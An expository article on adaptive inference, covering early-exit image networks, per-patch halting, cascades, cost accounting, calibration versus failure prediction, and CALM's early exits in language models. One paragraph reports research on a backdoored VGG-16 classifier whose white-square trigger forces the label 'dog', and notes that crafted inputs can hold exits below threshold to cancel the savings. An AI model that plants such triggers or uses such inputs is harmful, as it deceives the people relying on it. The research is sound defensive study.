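# Adaptive inference: spending less computation on easy inputs and more on hard ones

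## Basic ideas and how the cost is counted

Adaptive inference means running a trained AI model so that the amount of computation depends on the input. Inference is the use of a trained model, such as to label a photograph or answer a question. A conventional image classifier does the same work for every photograph, whether it shows a plain white cup or a half-hidden animal. An adaptive system stops early on inputs that look easy and works longer on those that look hard. Engineers first wanted this for phones and other small devices. It is now also used to decide how long a chatbot reasons before it answers and which of several models handles a request.

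### What happens when a model runs

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them with its own stored numbers (the weights, or parameters) and passes the result to the next layer. In image networks, the shallow layers extract simple features such as edges, and the deeper ones build on these (Laskaridis, Kouris and Lane, 2021, *Adaptive Inference through Early-Exit Networks*). An ordinary network gives its answer only after the last layer.

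A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the sentence "I love reading system papers", from *Breaking the Boundaries of Long-Context LLM Inference* (2025), is five tokens. The model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill. It then writes its answer one token at a time, in the decode phase, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 passes through the model's layers, each requiring all the layers' weights.

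Within each layer, a step called attention relates the current token to the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the system stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token at each layer in what is called the KV cache. The cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens it holds, but *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV cache management, points out that the total reading from it grows faster. Generating the thousandth token requires reading about a thousand entries, and the two-thousandth about two thousand, so doubling the length of an answer roughly quadruples the total reading, ignoring the prompt. The cache also complicates stopping early, because a token that stops at layer 4 leaves no keys and values in the layers above, and a later token that goes deeper needs them.

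Finally, hardware usually processes inputs in batches, because fetching the weights from memory takes much of the time in decoding and one fetch can serve the whole batch. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that one decoding step of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, took 25.4 milliseconds with 16 requests in the batch and 28.1 with 47. The larger batch produced nearly three times as many tokens in about a tenth more time.

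Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP*, looked at BERT, an older language network, with an exit attached to every layer. They used SST-2, a task that involves classifying a short piece of text as positive or negative in tone. The network reached high confidence in its initial layers on about 80% of the samples, so the later layers were mostly unnecessary for these. On some of the remaining samples, the network became confident of the wrong label, so a rule that stops at high confidence will also stop on some errors.

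### What a system can vary, and when it decides

A system can vary its computation in four main ways. It can change how many layers an input passes through, which is called early exit. It can change how many times it repeats the same block of layers, with a learned decision to stop, called halting. It can change how much text the model generates, either by drawing several sample answers to one question or by allowing more thinking tokens, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. Or it can switch between models and use the large one only for inputs that seem to need it.

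The system can decide how much computation to use on an input before, during or after a first attempt. A later decision can draw on more evidence, but the system has already done more computation by then. A router decides beforehand, from the request alone. An exit rule decides during the run by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. The small classifier that produces the score adds computation every time it runs, and Laskaridis and colleagues count this as pure overhead whenever the input goes on to the next layer anyway. A cascade decides afterwards. A model that needs less computation answers first, a check judges the answer, and the input goes to a model that needs more computation only if the answer is doubtful. The second model starts from nothing because it cannot reuse the first model's work.

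*Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the extra evidence helps on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports that a system must resolve. Two language models forecast, from the report alone, how likely a basic agent and a frontier agent were to succeed. These forecasts had some value for predicting success but almost none for predicting the difference between the two agents, with correlations between −0.07 and +0.05. Prediction improved a little after a failed first attempt, when a checker without access to the correct fix could tell somewhat better than chance which tasks further attempts would solve (0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

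Some networks process each input differently but don't vary the amount of computation, so they don't count as adaptive inference here. The most important are mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models. Some of their layers hold many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small gate scores the experts for each token and runs the k best. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K2, which runs 8 of its 384 experts for each token, so about 33 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters are active. The gate chooses which experts run but not how many, so a comma gets as much expert computation as the hardest step of a proof. The model uses less computation than a dense model of equal size, but the saving is the same for every token.

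A mixture-of-experts model becomes adaptive when the number of active parameters can vary from token to token. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from Meituan that includes experts that return their input unchanged. A token uses less computation when the gate picks several of these experts. The model activates between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters per token, with an average of about 27 billion. Meituan also ran a smaller comparison with a non-adaptive model that used the same average computation. The adaptive version had a lower error on held-out text, so the gain came from how the computation was distributed among tokens.

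Networks that only rescale their layers for each input can also be mistaken for networks that do adaptive inference. In *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, Li, Shang and Luo (2026) tested FeatureGate, a network in which a controller sets the strength of every layer for every token. The settings varied from input to input, but every layer still ran and the controller added its own work, so the network was 30.8% slower than a plain one.

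### Difficulty is not the same as benefit

It is natural to say that hard inputs deserve more computation. This runs together two quantities. Difficulty is how likely the system is to fail on an input as things stand. Benefit is how much more computation would change that:

benefit = P(correct with more computation) − P(correct with less)

An input's difficulty only limits how much extra computation can help. If a model already gets an input right 98% of the time, its accuracy can rise by at most two percentage points. If it gets an input right 5% of the time, its accuracy could rise by 95 points, but it may still be 5% after ten times the computation. When each input would need the same amount of extra computation and every error matters equally, a fixed budget prevents the most errors if it is used on the inputs where accuracy would rise most, however hard they are.

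Difficulty also depends on the model. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines it as the least reasoning a given model needs to reach the right answer, so one model may solve a problem with little reasoning while another cannot solve it.

The evidence on how difficulty relates to the benefit of extra computation is mixed. He and colleagues compared cheap and premium systems on SWE-bench Lite and found that benefit fell steeply as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.78. No system solved 76 of the 300 tasks, so the premium systems' extra computation was wasted on them. Without those tasks, the correlation was still −0.49. Part of this follows from the definitions, because difficulty was the average failure rate over all sixteen systems, so a premium system's failure on a task both raised its difficulty and lowered its measured benefit. The more practical finding is that difficulty estimated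 in advance from the bug report had almost no relation to benefit.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite trend, in which hard tasks gained most. With 15 to 20 times the computation of a single chain of reasoning, accuracy rose by 2.2 points from 94.4% on easy tasks, by 8.5 points from 53.0% on medium tasks, and by 9.0 points from 8.4% on hard tasks. But the gain on hard tasks was barely larger than on medium ones, and more than 80% of hard tasks still failed. The two results are probably compatible. Extra computation tends to help little where the model already succeeds and where it has no chance, so whether a benchmark shows the benefit rising or falling with difficulty depends on how many of its tasks the model cannot solve.

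The benefit of extra computation can also be negative. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) covers a task in several African languages in which the system must judge how one sentence bears on another. Escalating to more computation corrected 24.7% of the examples, spoiled 11.2% that had been right, and left 64.1% unchanged, so escalating everything gains 13.5 points. An oracle allocation, the best possible choice with hindsight, would escalate only the examples that get corrected, gaining 24.7 points with about a quarter of the escalations. The 11.2-point difference is the most that a decision rule could gain over escalating everything, though no real system has hindsight.

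Extra computation that is useless or harmful is usually called overthinking. In image networks, it occurs when a later exit gives a wrong answer after an earlier exit gave the right one. In reasoning models, it takes the form of overly long reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1-32B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Each extra 500 thinking tokens added 3.2 points of accuracy at budgets below 2,000 tokens and 1.8 points between 2,000 and 4,000. Beyond 12,000, extra tokens reduced accuracy.

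### Five ways to count the cost

A claim that a method "saves 40%" means little unless the reader knows what was measured. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) showed that common efficiency measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, a problem that especially affects adaptive systems.

Operations, usually called FLOPs, are the additions and multiplications a model performs. Their count does not depend on the hardware, which makes it convenient for research papers. But it does not reflect the time spent fetching data from memory or whether steps can run in parallel.

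Latency is how long an answer takes, and throughput is how much work the machine finishes per second. If a machine processes 100 images together in one second, its throughput is 100 images per second, but the latency for each image is one second. Larger batches generally improve throughput and worsen latency, so a service for users who are waiting for answers may need different settings from one that uses the same system to label an archive overnight.

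Energy use depends heavily on how busy the hardware is. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, and *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) concludes that energy per token is "not a property of the model alone". In one of Chung's comparisons, Qwen 3 32B wrote an average of 627 tokens in ordinary conversation and 7,035 when it solved problems with reasoning switched on. The token count rose about 11-fold, but energy per answer rose 23-fold, from 95 to 2,192 joules. The longer answers filled the memory with KV cache, which reduced the largest possible batch from 512 requests to 128 and about doubled the energy per token.

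The bill is what a customer pays. Providers charge a price per input token and another per output token, so

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

and thinking tokens count as output even where the customer never sees them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, gave the same lottery problem to GPT-5.2, at $14 per million output tokens, and to Gemini 3 Flash, at $3. Both answered correctly. GPT-5.2 produced 1,023 output tokens, for about 1.4 cents, and Gemini 3 Flash produced 12,335, nearly all of them thinking, for about 3.7 cents. In the first version of the study the model with the lower listed price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons, and Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, cites a later version that puts the share at roughly one in three. Thinking tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of reasoning runs in *The Reasoning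 Tax* (2026).

Wrong answers cost money too, so Moon divides the total spent by the number of correct answers. In one test, 150 calls to Claude Sonnet 5 at an average of 7.0 cents produced 137 correct answers, so each correct answer cost 7.7 cents. This figure is fairer for comparing systems that differ in accuracy, though it doesn't count any harm the 13 wrong answers might do.

### An example with twelve layers

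Take a network of 12 layers with one early exit, after layer 4. Suppose that 60% of inputs leave there and the other 40% run all 12. The mean depth is

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2 layers

which is 60% of the full cost, if the exit itself costs nothing. For inputs that arrive one at a time the saving of 40% is real, in operations and more or less in time.

Now let the inputs arrive in batches of eight, and let each batch wait for its slowest member. The batch stops at layer 4 only if all eight inputs exit there. If they are independent of one another, the probability is 0.6 multiplied by itself eight times, about 1.7%. In the other 98.3% of cases the batch runs to the end, and its mean depth is

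0.017 × 4 + 0.983 × 12 ≈ 11.9 layers

The saving has shrunk from 40% to about 1%, although the network, the exit rule and the inputs are the same as before. Most of the loss occurs at quite small batch sizes:

| Inputs in the batch | Chance that all exit at layer 4 | Mean layers run | Share of full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 7.2 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 9.1 | 76% |
| 4 | 13% | 11.0 | 91% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 11.9 | 99% |

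The obvious remedy is to remove each input from the batch when it is ready to exit and continue with the rest. This brings the operations back down to 7.2 layers per input. When a language model is decoding, however, the time does not fall in proportion, because the machine must still fetch the weights of layers 5 to 12 for the remaining three or so inputs, which takes nearly as long as fetching them for eight. Liu and colleagues make this point with the same formula, and their serving system holds back unfinished tokens until it can process those from several steps with one fetch.

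## Image classifiers that stop at an intermediate layer

The idea of stopping early on easy inputs predates deep learning. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector that scanned a photograph with a small window at many positions and sizes. Almost none of these windows contain a face. The detector ran each window through a chain of classifiers, starting with a very simple one, and dropped the window as soon as any classifier rejected it. Only windows that resembled a face reached the final classifiers, which required the most computation.

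That cascade could stop early only when its answer was "no face". A network that sorts photographs into ten or a thousand classes must be able to stop early with any of them, so it needs a complete classifier at every stopping point. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, cite the face detector as a motivation for such a network, though a simpler design came first.

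### Training the exits and setting the thresholds

That design comes from *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017), first presented in 2016. *BranchyNet* adds side branches to three existing image networks. A branch leaves the main network after an early layer, has one or more layers of its own, and ends in an intermediate classifier, which assigns a probability to every class. AlexNet, for example, has eight layers, and its two branches leave after the first and second.

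Each exit has its own loss, a number that is small when the exit gives the right class a high probability. Training minimises a weighted sum over all N exits, including the last:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_N L_N

All the exits share the early layers, so training adjusts those layers for every exit at once. Teerapittayanon and colleagues found that giving the early branches more weight during training also made the later ones more accurate. They attribute this to the extra exits keeping the network from fitting quirks of the training images.

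BranchyNet's exit rule uses entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. *DistrEE* (2025), a later early-exit design for small devices, gives the formula as

entropy = −Σ p log p

summed over the classes. (The BranchyNet paper prints it without the minus sign.) With natural logarithms, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.11, and probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% have an entropy of 1.03. If the entropy is below the exit's threshold, the network returns the most probable class and stops. Otherwise the image goes on to the next exit, and the last exit always answers.

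Most later designs use a simpler rule than entropy and stop when the largest probability exceeds a threshold. The two rules can give different results. If one image gets 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", and another gets 60% for "cat" and 4% for each of ten other classes, both have the same maximum probability. But the second has much higher entropy (1.59 against 0.67), so it is much less certain under the entropy rule, even though "cat" has no close rival there.

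Either rule turns one trained network into a whole range of them. If the maximum-probability threshold is above 1, no image leaves early and the original network is back. As the threshold falls, more images leave, the mean cost drops, and sooner or later accuracy drops too. Plotting accuracy against mean cost for each threshold gives a curve, and an engineer can pick a point on it without retraining. Teerapittayanon and colleagues picked the following points for their three networks, the first tested on handwritten digits and the other two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

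| Network | Images leaving at the first exit | Accuracy, original → with exits | Time per image on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 94.3% | 99.20% → 99.25% | 1.58 → 0.34 ms |
| AlexNet | 65.6% | 78.38% → 79.19% | 3.15 → 1.30 ms |
| ResNet-110 | 41.5% | 80.70% → 79.17% | 70.9 → 37.2 ms |

The ResNet ran almost twice as fast but lost 1.5 points of accuracy. A stricter threshold would have kept its accuracy but saved much less time. All these times were measured with one image processed at a time, so the batching problem in the twelve-layer example doesn't affect them.

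When a network has several exits, Huang and colleagues derive all the thresholds from a computation budget. They assume that a fixed fraction q of the images reaching any exit will leave there, find the q that uses up the budget, and then set each threshold on held-out images so that the planned share leaves. If reaching three exits takes 1, 2 and 3 units of computation and q is one half, the shares are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. The average image then uses 1.57 units, about half of what the full network uses. Each threshold is only a cutoff in the ranking of images by confidence and has no meaning as a probability.

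### How early exits can harm later layers

Adding exits to an ordinary network can make its final classifier less accurate. Huang and colleagues attached one intermediate classifier to a ResNet and trained the two together on CIFAR-100. The final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7%, and it fell more when the exit was earlier. They attribute this to the intermediate classifier training the layers before it to produce features that are immediately useful, and to discard details that later layers need.

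They address this with dense connections, which give each layer the outputs of all earlier layers, so a later layer can recover a detail that the layer just before it has discarded. With these connections, the final accuracy hardly depended on where the exit was.

Early exits in a conventional network are also inaccurate, because the network starts with fine detail and only gradually combines it into the coarse view of the whole image that a classifier needs to name the main object. A Multi-Scale Dense Network addresses this by computing fine and coarse representations of the image side by side from the first layer. The classifiers use only the coarse representation, while later layers can still use the fine one.

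On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network reached about 75% accuracy with an average of 1.7 billion operations per image, about six percentage points higher than a non-adaptive ResNet with the same number of operations. Huang and colleagues also tried early stopping without the new design. They lined up five ResNets of increasing size, sent easy images through the smallest only, and averaged the predictions for harder ones. This did no better than a single ResNet, probably because each network computed the same low-level features again. This suggests that the gain depended on the shared layers and multi-scale features as well as early stopping.

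Adding exits may not always harm a network without dense connections. AlexNet improved in the BranchyNet experiments, and Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, trained four ordinary architectures together with exits on three datasets. At the best threshold, all twelve combinations matched or beat the original network. The loss weights may explain the difference from Huang's result. Huang's test weighted the intermediate and final classifiers equally, whereas Kaya and colleagues started each exit at a weight of 0.01 and gradually raised it to the fraction of the network's total computation needed to reach that exit. The safest course is to freeze the original network and train only the exits, because its final answers then cannot change, but Laskaridis and colleagues note that the exits may be less accurate than with joint training.

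### Correct answers that later layers lose

Freezing also lets researchers study what happens inside an ordinary network. Kaya and colleagues attached six exits to VGG-16, a standard image network, at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its total operations. They tested it on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and recorded the predictions from the six exits and the final output for each image. They define overthinking as any case where an exit before the final output already predicts the correct class.

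For 71% of the images, at least one exit before the last gave the correct answer, and 24% were already right at the first exit. Another 4% needed the full network, and every exit was wrong on the remaining 25%. Stopping at the first correct answer for each image would reduce mean computation by 43%. The possible reduction was larger on easier tasks, averaging 73% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on CIFAR-100 across four architectures.

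Later layers also often replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one. VGG-16's final accuracy was 59%, but at least one of its seven predictions was right for 75% of the images. So for 16% of all images, an earlier prediction was right and the final one was wrong. These images made up about two-fifths of the network's errors. Among the networks Kaya and colleagues tested, the highest such share was about half. From images that only the first exit classified correctly, they suggest that this exit responds to the overall shape, while later layers pick up misleading details. In one picture, the exposed top of a banana led the final classifier to predict "ice cream".

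The 75% is an oracle figure, since it counts an image as correct if any of seven attempts was correct. Some of the correct early answers that the network later lost were probably lucky guesses between two or three plausible classes. The lost answers had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, which is consistent with guessing.

That low confidence also limits what an exit rule can recover, because these images fail the test at the very exit where they should leave. With the original weights frozen, VGG-16's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet depended on the budget as follows:

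| Mean cost, as a share of the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| at most 25% | 34.4% |
| at most 50% | 44.2% |
| at most 75% | 58.5% |
| best threshold, no limit | 60.4% |
| original network | 58.6% |

Stopping early therefore saved a quarter of the operations with almost no loss of accuracy, compared with the ideal 43%, and recovered at most 1.8 of the 16 percentage points of lost accuracy. The paper's headline accuracy gain of "up to 8%" appears to be relative and to come from joint training, which raised the same network's accuracy from 58.6% to 63.4%. Much of that gain comes from better training rather than from stopping early.

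Early stopping recovered far more accuracy when Kaya and colleagues tested a VGG-16 with a backdoor, a hidden flaw planted during training. The backdoor made the network label almost any image "dog" if a small white square appeared in the corner. The network's final accuracy on such images was 12%, but the fourth exit was right on 87% of them, and the damage appeared only in later layers. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, accuracy on these images rose to 84%. However, the attacker had not planned for exits, and exits give attackers a new target. A manipulated image can keep every exit below its threshold, which cancels the saving in computation.

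### Reusing the predictions of earlier exits

When an exit is not confident enough, a conventional early-exit network discards that exit's prediction. Kaya and colleagues had already used these predictions to detect errors. They added up how far each one differed from the final prediction, and a large total was a better sign of an error than low confidence at the final layer. This check requires running the whole network, so it saves no computation by itself.

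Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Time Waste*, feed the earlier predictions into the decision to stop. They leave the original network frozen and reuse the predictions in two ways. First, each exit receives the class scores of the exit before it, along with the features of its own layer, so it can correct an earlier answer and need not start from nothing. Training blocks any adjustment from flowing back to the earlier exit, which would otherwise get worse at its own job. Second, the system combines the probabilities of all exits so far in a weighted geometric mean. For class i at exit m, the combined probability is

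q = (1/Z) × b × p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × p_m^w_m

where p₁ to p_m are the probabilities that the exits give to class i, the weights w and the class factor b come from training, and Z makes the results add up to 1.

Multiplying the exits' probabilities lets one exit nearly rule out a class. If the first exit gives 90% to "airplane" and 10% to "bird", and the second gives 1% and 99%, a plain average puts "airplane" at 45.5%, while a geometric mean with equal weights puts it at 23%. A confident early mistake is therefore less likely to end the computation.

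With ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, Zero Time Waste matched the original network's accuracy of 68.4% using three-quarters of the computation. With half the computation, it reached 62.1%, against 57.2% for a Shallow-Deep Network. Part of that lead may come from a weak rerun of the Shallow-Deep Network, because Kaya and colleagues, who introduced the method, reported 61.2% for the same architecture, dataset and budget. On full ImageNet, Zero Time Waste led by about one percentage point at 25%, 50% and 75% of the original network's computation.

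Wołczyk and colleagues estimate that perfect use of earlier answers would raise a VGG-16's accuracy from 71.5% to 82.9%. They describe this as avoiding over 60% of its mistakes, though those figures imply 40%. Reuse can't help where all the early exits make the same mistake. Their network labelled some photographs of birds against the sky as airplanes because the early exits responded to the sharp grey outlines before the later layers could respond to subtler features.

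### Halting parts of an image separately

All these networks stop at one layer for the whole image, even if most of it is empty sky. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes each as a token, much as a language model processes words, so different patches can stop at different layers. *A-ViT* (Yin, Vahdat and colleagues, 2021) uses this to set a stopping layer for each patch.

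In every layer, one of the numbers representing a patch serves as a halting score between 0 and 1. The system adds up the patch's scores across layers and removes the patch once the total reaches almost 1. With scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, a patch stops after the fourth layer. The network learns the scores from a training loss with two extra terms. One penalises every layer that a patch uses, and the other draws the average depth towards a chosen target. Without the second term, the network tended to halt patches too early or too late.

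A-ViT increased the throughput of DeiT-Tiny, a small model, by 62%, from 2,100 to 3,400 images per second, and that of the larger DeiT-Small by 38%. Each model lost 0.3 points of accuracy. These speeds were measured on ordinary graphics processors, so they are stronger evidence of a real speedup than a count of operations. When patches could halt separately, they used an average of 7.2 of the 12 layers, whereas halting them all together took 10.0 layers for the same accuracy of 71.0%.

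A simpler way to gain speed is to train a shallower network. Yin and colleagues trained an eight-layer DeiT-Tiny that ran about as fast as A-ViT, but A-ViT was 1.4 points more accurate. The shallower network is close to a matched-compute baseline, so the result suggests that choosing which patches to process further improved accuracy.

Accuracy fell by 0.3 points on average, but it changed much more in some classes. It fell from 58% to 38% for muzzles and from 80% to 62% for sewing machines, and rose from 56% to 74% for thrones. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so the drop for muzzles is ten images. These are the most extreme changes among a thousand classes, so some of the change is likely due to chance. Anyone who relies on a particular class would still benefit from checking its accuracy separately.

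### Does better calibration mean better exits?

Every confidence-based exit rule depends on the quality of the confidence score. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

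ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Neural networks are often overconfident. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) states a common view that confidence-based exits are prone to failure because networks are typically miscalibrated. If so, calibrating the exits should improve decisions about when to stop.

A perfectly calibrated network can be worse than an overconfident one at choosing which images to stop early, as an invented example shows. Two networks each classify the same ten images at an exit a third of the way through their computation. Both get seven right at that exit, and both would get all ten right if they ran in full. Network A gives every image a confidence of 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated. Network B is badly overconfident, giving 99% to its seven correct answers and 95% to its three wrong ones. With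 a threshold of 97%, B's seven correctly classified images exit early and the other three continue, so B gets all ten right with 53% of the full computation. No threshold can separate A's correct answers from its errors, because they all have the same confidence. Letting seven of A's images exit at random would use the same amount of computation and give 7.9 correct answers on average.

B is good at failure prediction, which means ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is 1 for B and 0.5 for A, which is no better than guessing. Calibration would matter if an engineer set the threshold at 90% expecting 90% accuracy, because all ten of B's images would then exit early. Choosing the threshold on held-out images, as risk control also does, avoids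 that mistake.

Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration*, tested whether better calibration means better performance in Multi-Scale Dense Networks. They first calibrated each exit by temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They then multiplied the constant by 3 to make the network underconfident, or by 0.3 to make it overconfident, and refitted the thresholds each time. The overconfident network had a much larger calibration error than the calibrated one but was more accurate for the same amount of computation.

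Temperature scaling changes the order in which images rank by confidence. In Kubaty and colleagues' toy example, one image has probabilities of 45%, 40%, 10% and 5%, and another has 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. The first has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 0.3, its confidence rises to 59%, but the second image's rises to 77% because its top class has no close rival. The overconfident network's advantage presumably came from such changes in the ranking, not from overconfidence itself.

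Their second experiment supports this reading. They distorted the confidence scores with a formula that preserves the images' ranking, and the calibration error grew sharply while the curves of accuracy against computation stayed nearly identical. This was almost mathematically guaranteed, because thresholds set to let a given share of images exit will select the same images whenever the ranking is the same. Still, it shows that calibration error can change greatly without affecting the exits. For ordinary classifiers, *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* had already found most calibration methods useless or harmful for detecting errors.

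If an exit and every later exit are wrong about an image, as on a quarter of the images in the VGG-16 study, continuing wastes computation. Ranking correct answers above wrong ones is therefore not quite the right goal for an exit. Kubaty and colleagues instead count stopping as right if the current answer is correct or if no later exit would be correct. Their early-exit failure prediction score measures how well confidence ranks the images for which stopping is right above the others. The score was highest for the overconfident network in the first experiment and equal for all three networks in the second, in line with their performance.

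The revised paper, *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2026), makes the more moderate claim that calibration alone is not enough. Kubaty and colleagues trained a small additional network at each exit to predict whether stopping is right. With a quarter of the full computation, a Multi-Scale Dense Network on CIFAR-100 reached 71.4% accuracy without correction, 71.9% with calibration and 73.3% with the new predictor, even though the predictor's calibration error was far worse than that of the calibrated exits. At three-quarters of the computation, the three accuracies were within about 0.1 points of one another. Training the same small network to predict only whether the current answer was correct gave well-calibrated exits but a less accurate system, so the additional parameters alone do not explain the gain.

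## Language models that stop early on easy tokens

An early exit in a language model can change all the text that follows, whereas in an image classifier it can spoil only one answer. Exiting early also leaves gaps in the KV cache. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced CALM, a method that addresses both problems and provides a statistical guarantee on the result.

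The early-stopping model builds on T5, an older Google model with eight encoder layers that read the prompt and eight decoder layers that write the answer. Only the decoder stops early. Each decoder layer can pass its result to a shared output classifier, which gives a probability to each of the 32,128 tokens in the vocabulary. As in image networks, training minimises a weighted sum of the losses at all the exits. The weights rise in proportion to depth, so the eighth layer's loss counts eight times as much as the first's. This weighting mostly preserved the full model's quality.

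### How CALM decides when to stop

After each decoder layer, CALM computes a confidence score and stops if the score reaches a threshold. Schuster and colleagues compared three scores. The softmax response is the gap between the two highest token probabilities, so if "the" gets 70% and "a" gets 20%, the score is 0.5. Hidden-state saturation is the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the previous layer's output, and a value near 1 means the layer changed almost nothing. The early-exit classifier is a small added component that estimates how likely the current top token is to match the final layer's. It is trained separately, with the rest of the model frozen.

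The softmax response allowed the largest cut in layers, but each check takes about 16 million multiplications (512 numbers per token times 32,128 vocabulary entries), several times as many as a decoder layer. The check adds little time, because the next layer can start while it runs. The saturation score takes almost no computation, but using it to decide when to stop often did worse than running the same number of layers for every token.

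Mistakes near the start of a text do more damage, because more tokens come after them. Schuster and colleagues confirmed this by replacing a single token in a summary and letting the full model write the rest. The earlier the replacement, the further the summary's score fell. CALM can therefore start strict and relax as the text grows:

threshold at token t = 0.9λ + 0.1 e^(−τt/N)

Here λ is the base setting, N is the maximum length and τ controls how fast the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold falls from 0.82 at the start to 0.73 halfway through and 0.72 at the end. Even this small drop gave much finer control. With a constant threshold, trying to save a little more computation could suddenly reduce similarity to the full model's text by over 10 points. The falling threshold offered several settings in between.

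When a token stops at layer 3, CALM copies its layer-3 output upwards, and each skipped layer computes its own keys and values from the copy. This takes far less computation than running those layers. To test the copying separately, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's. On news summaries, the oracle used an average of 1.5 of the 8 layers. It scored 38.2 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary, against 38.3 for the full model. Copying layer 3's finished keys and values, rather than its output, reduced the score to 23.0. The oracle has to know the final layer's answer, so it saves nothing in practice, but its result shows how much computation a better confidence score could save on this model.

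### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

CALM's user chooses a tolerance δ for the average disagreement between the early-exit text and the full model's text, where 0 means that two texts match and 1 that they have nothing in common. The user also chooses ε, the acceptable chance that calibration goes wrong. CALM then looks for a low threshold that satisfies

P(average disagreement ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

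It would be risky to pick the lowest threshold that stays within δ on some held-out prompts, because that threshold may owe its result to luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely such luck is. If the true average disagreement is above δ, the chance of measuring an average of Ê or less on n prompts, for Ê below δ, is at most

p = e^(−2n(δ − Ê)²)

CALM accepts a threshold only if p is at most ε. It tests the candidates from the highest down and stops at the first failure. Suppose that δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and n = 1,000, and that the measurements are as follows:

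| Threshold | Measured disagreement | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 | accept |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | accept |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.007 | accept |
| 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.17 | stop |

CALM would use a threshold of 0.85. A threshold of 0.80 fails even though its measured disagreement is below the tolerance, because 1,000 prompts are too few to rule out that the low measurement is due to chance.

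Testing many candidates normally raises the chance that a bad one, whose true disagreement exceeds δ, passes. The fixed order prevents this because CALM must accept the highest bad threshold before it can test any other bad one. The chance that it accepts that threshold is at most ε, so the chance of ending up with any bad threshold is also at most ε, however long the list is. If the first test fails, CALM runs the full model on everything. In their experiments, Schuster and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a tighter one, which can let CALM accept lower thresholds on the same data.

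With ε = 0.05 and the softmax response, they reported these results:

| Task | Mean answer length | Layers and speedup, δ = 0.1 | Layers and speedup, δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles | 82 tokens | 5.7 of 8, 1.4× | 2.6 of 8, 2.6× |
| Translating English into French | 39 tokens | 3.4 of 8, 2.0× | 1.8 of 8, 2.8× |
| Answering questions about a paragraph | 5 tokens | 1.7 of 8, 1.6× | 1.0 of 8, 1.9× |

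At the looser setting, the question-answering model used barely more than one decoder layer but was less than twice as fast, because early exit speeds up only the writing, and reading the paragraph takes nearly as long as writing such a short answer. When summarizing at δ = 0.1, the decoder finished sooner than the full model even though it performed about 2.3 times as many operations per token. Nearly all of the extra operations were for confidence checks.

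If reference answers are available, the user can limit the increase in error instead of the disagreement with the full model. An early answer that differs from the full model's but is equally good then doesn't count as a loss. With a tolerance of 0.05 on this measure, summarising was 3.5 times as fast, the largest speedup in the study.

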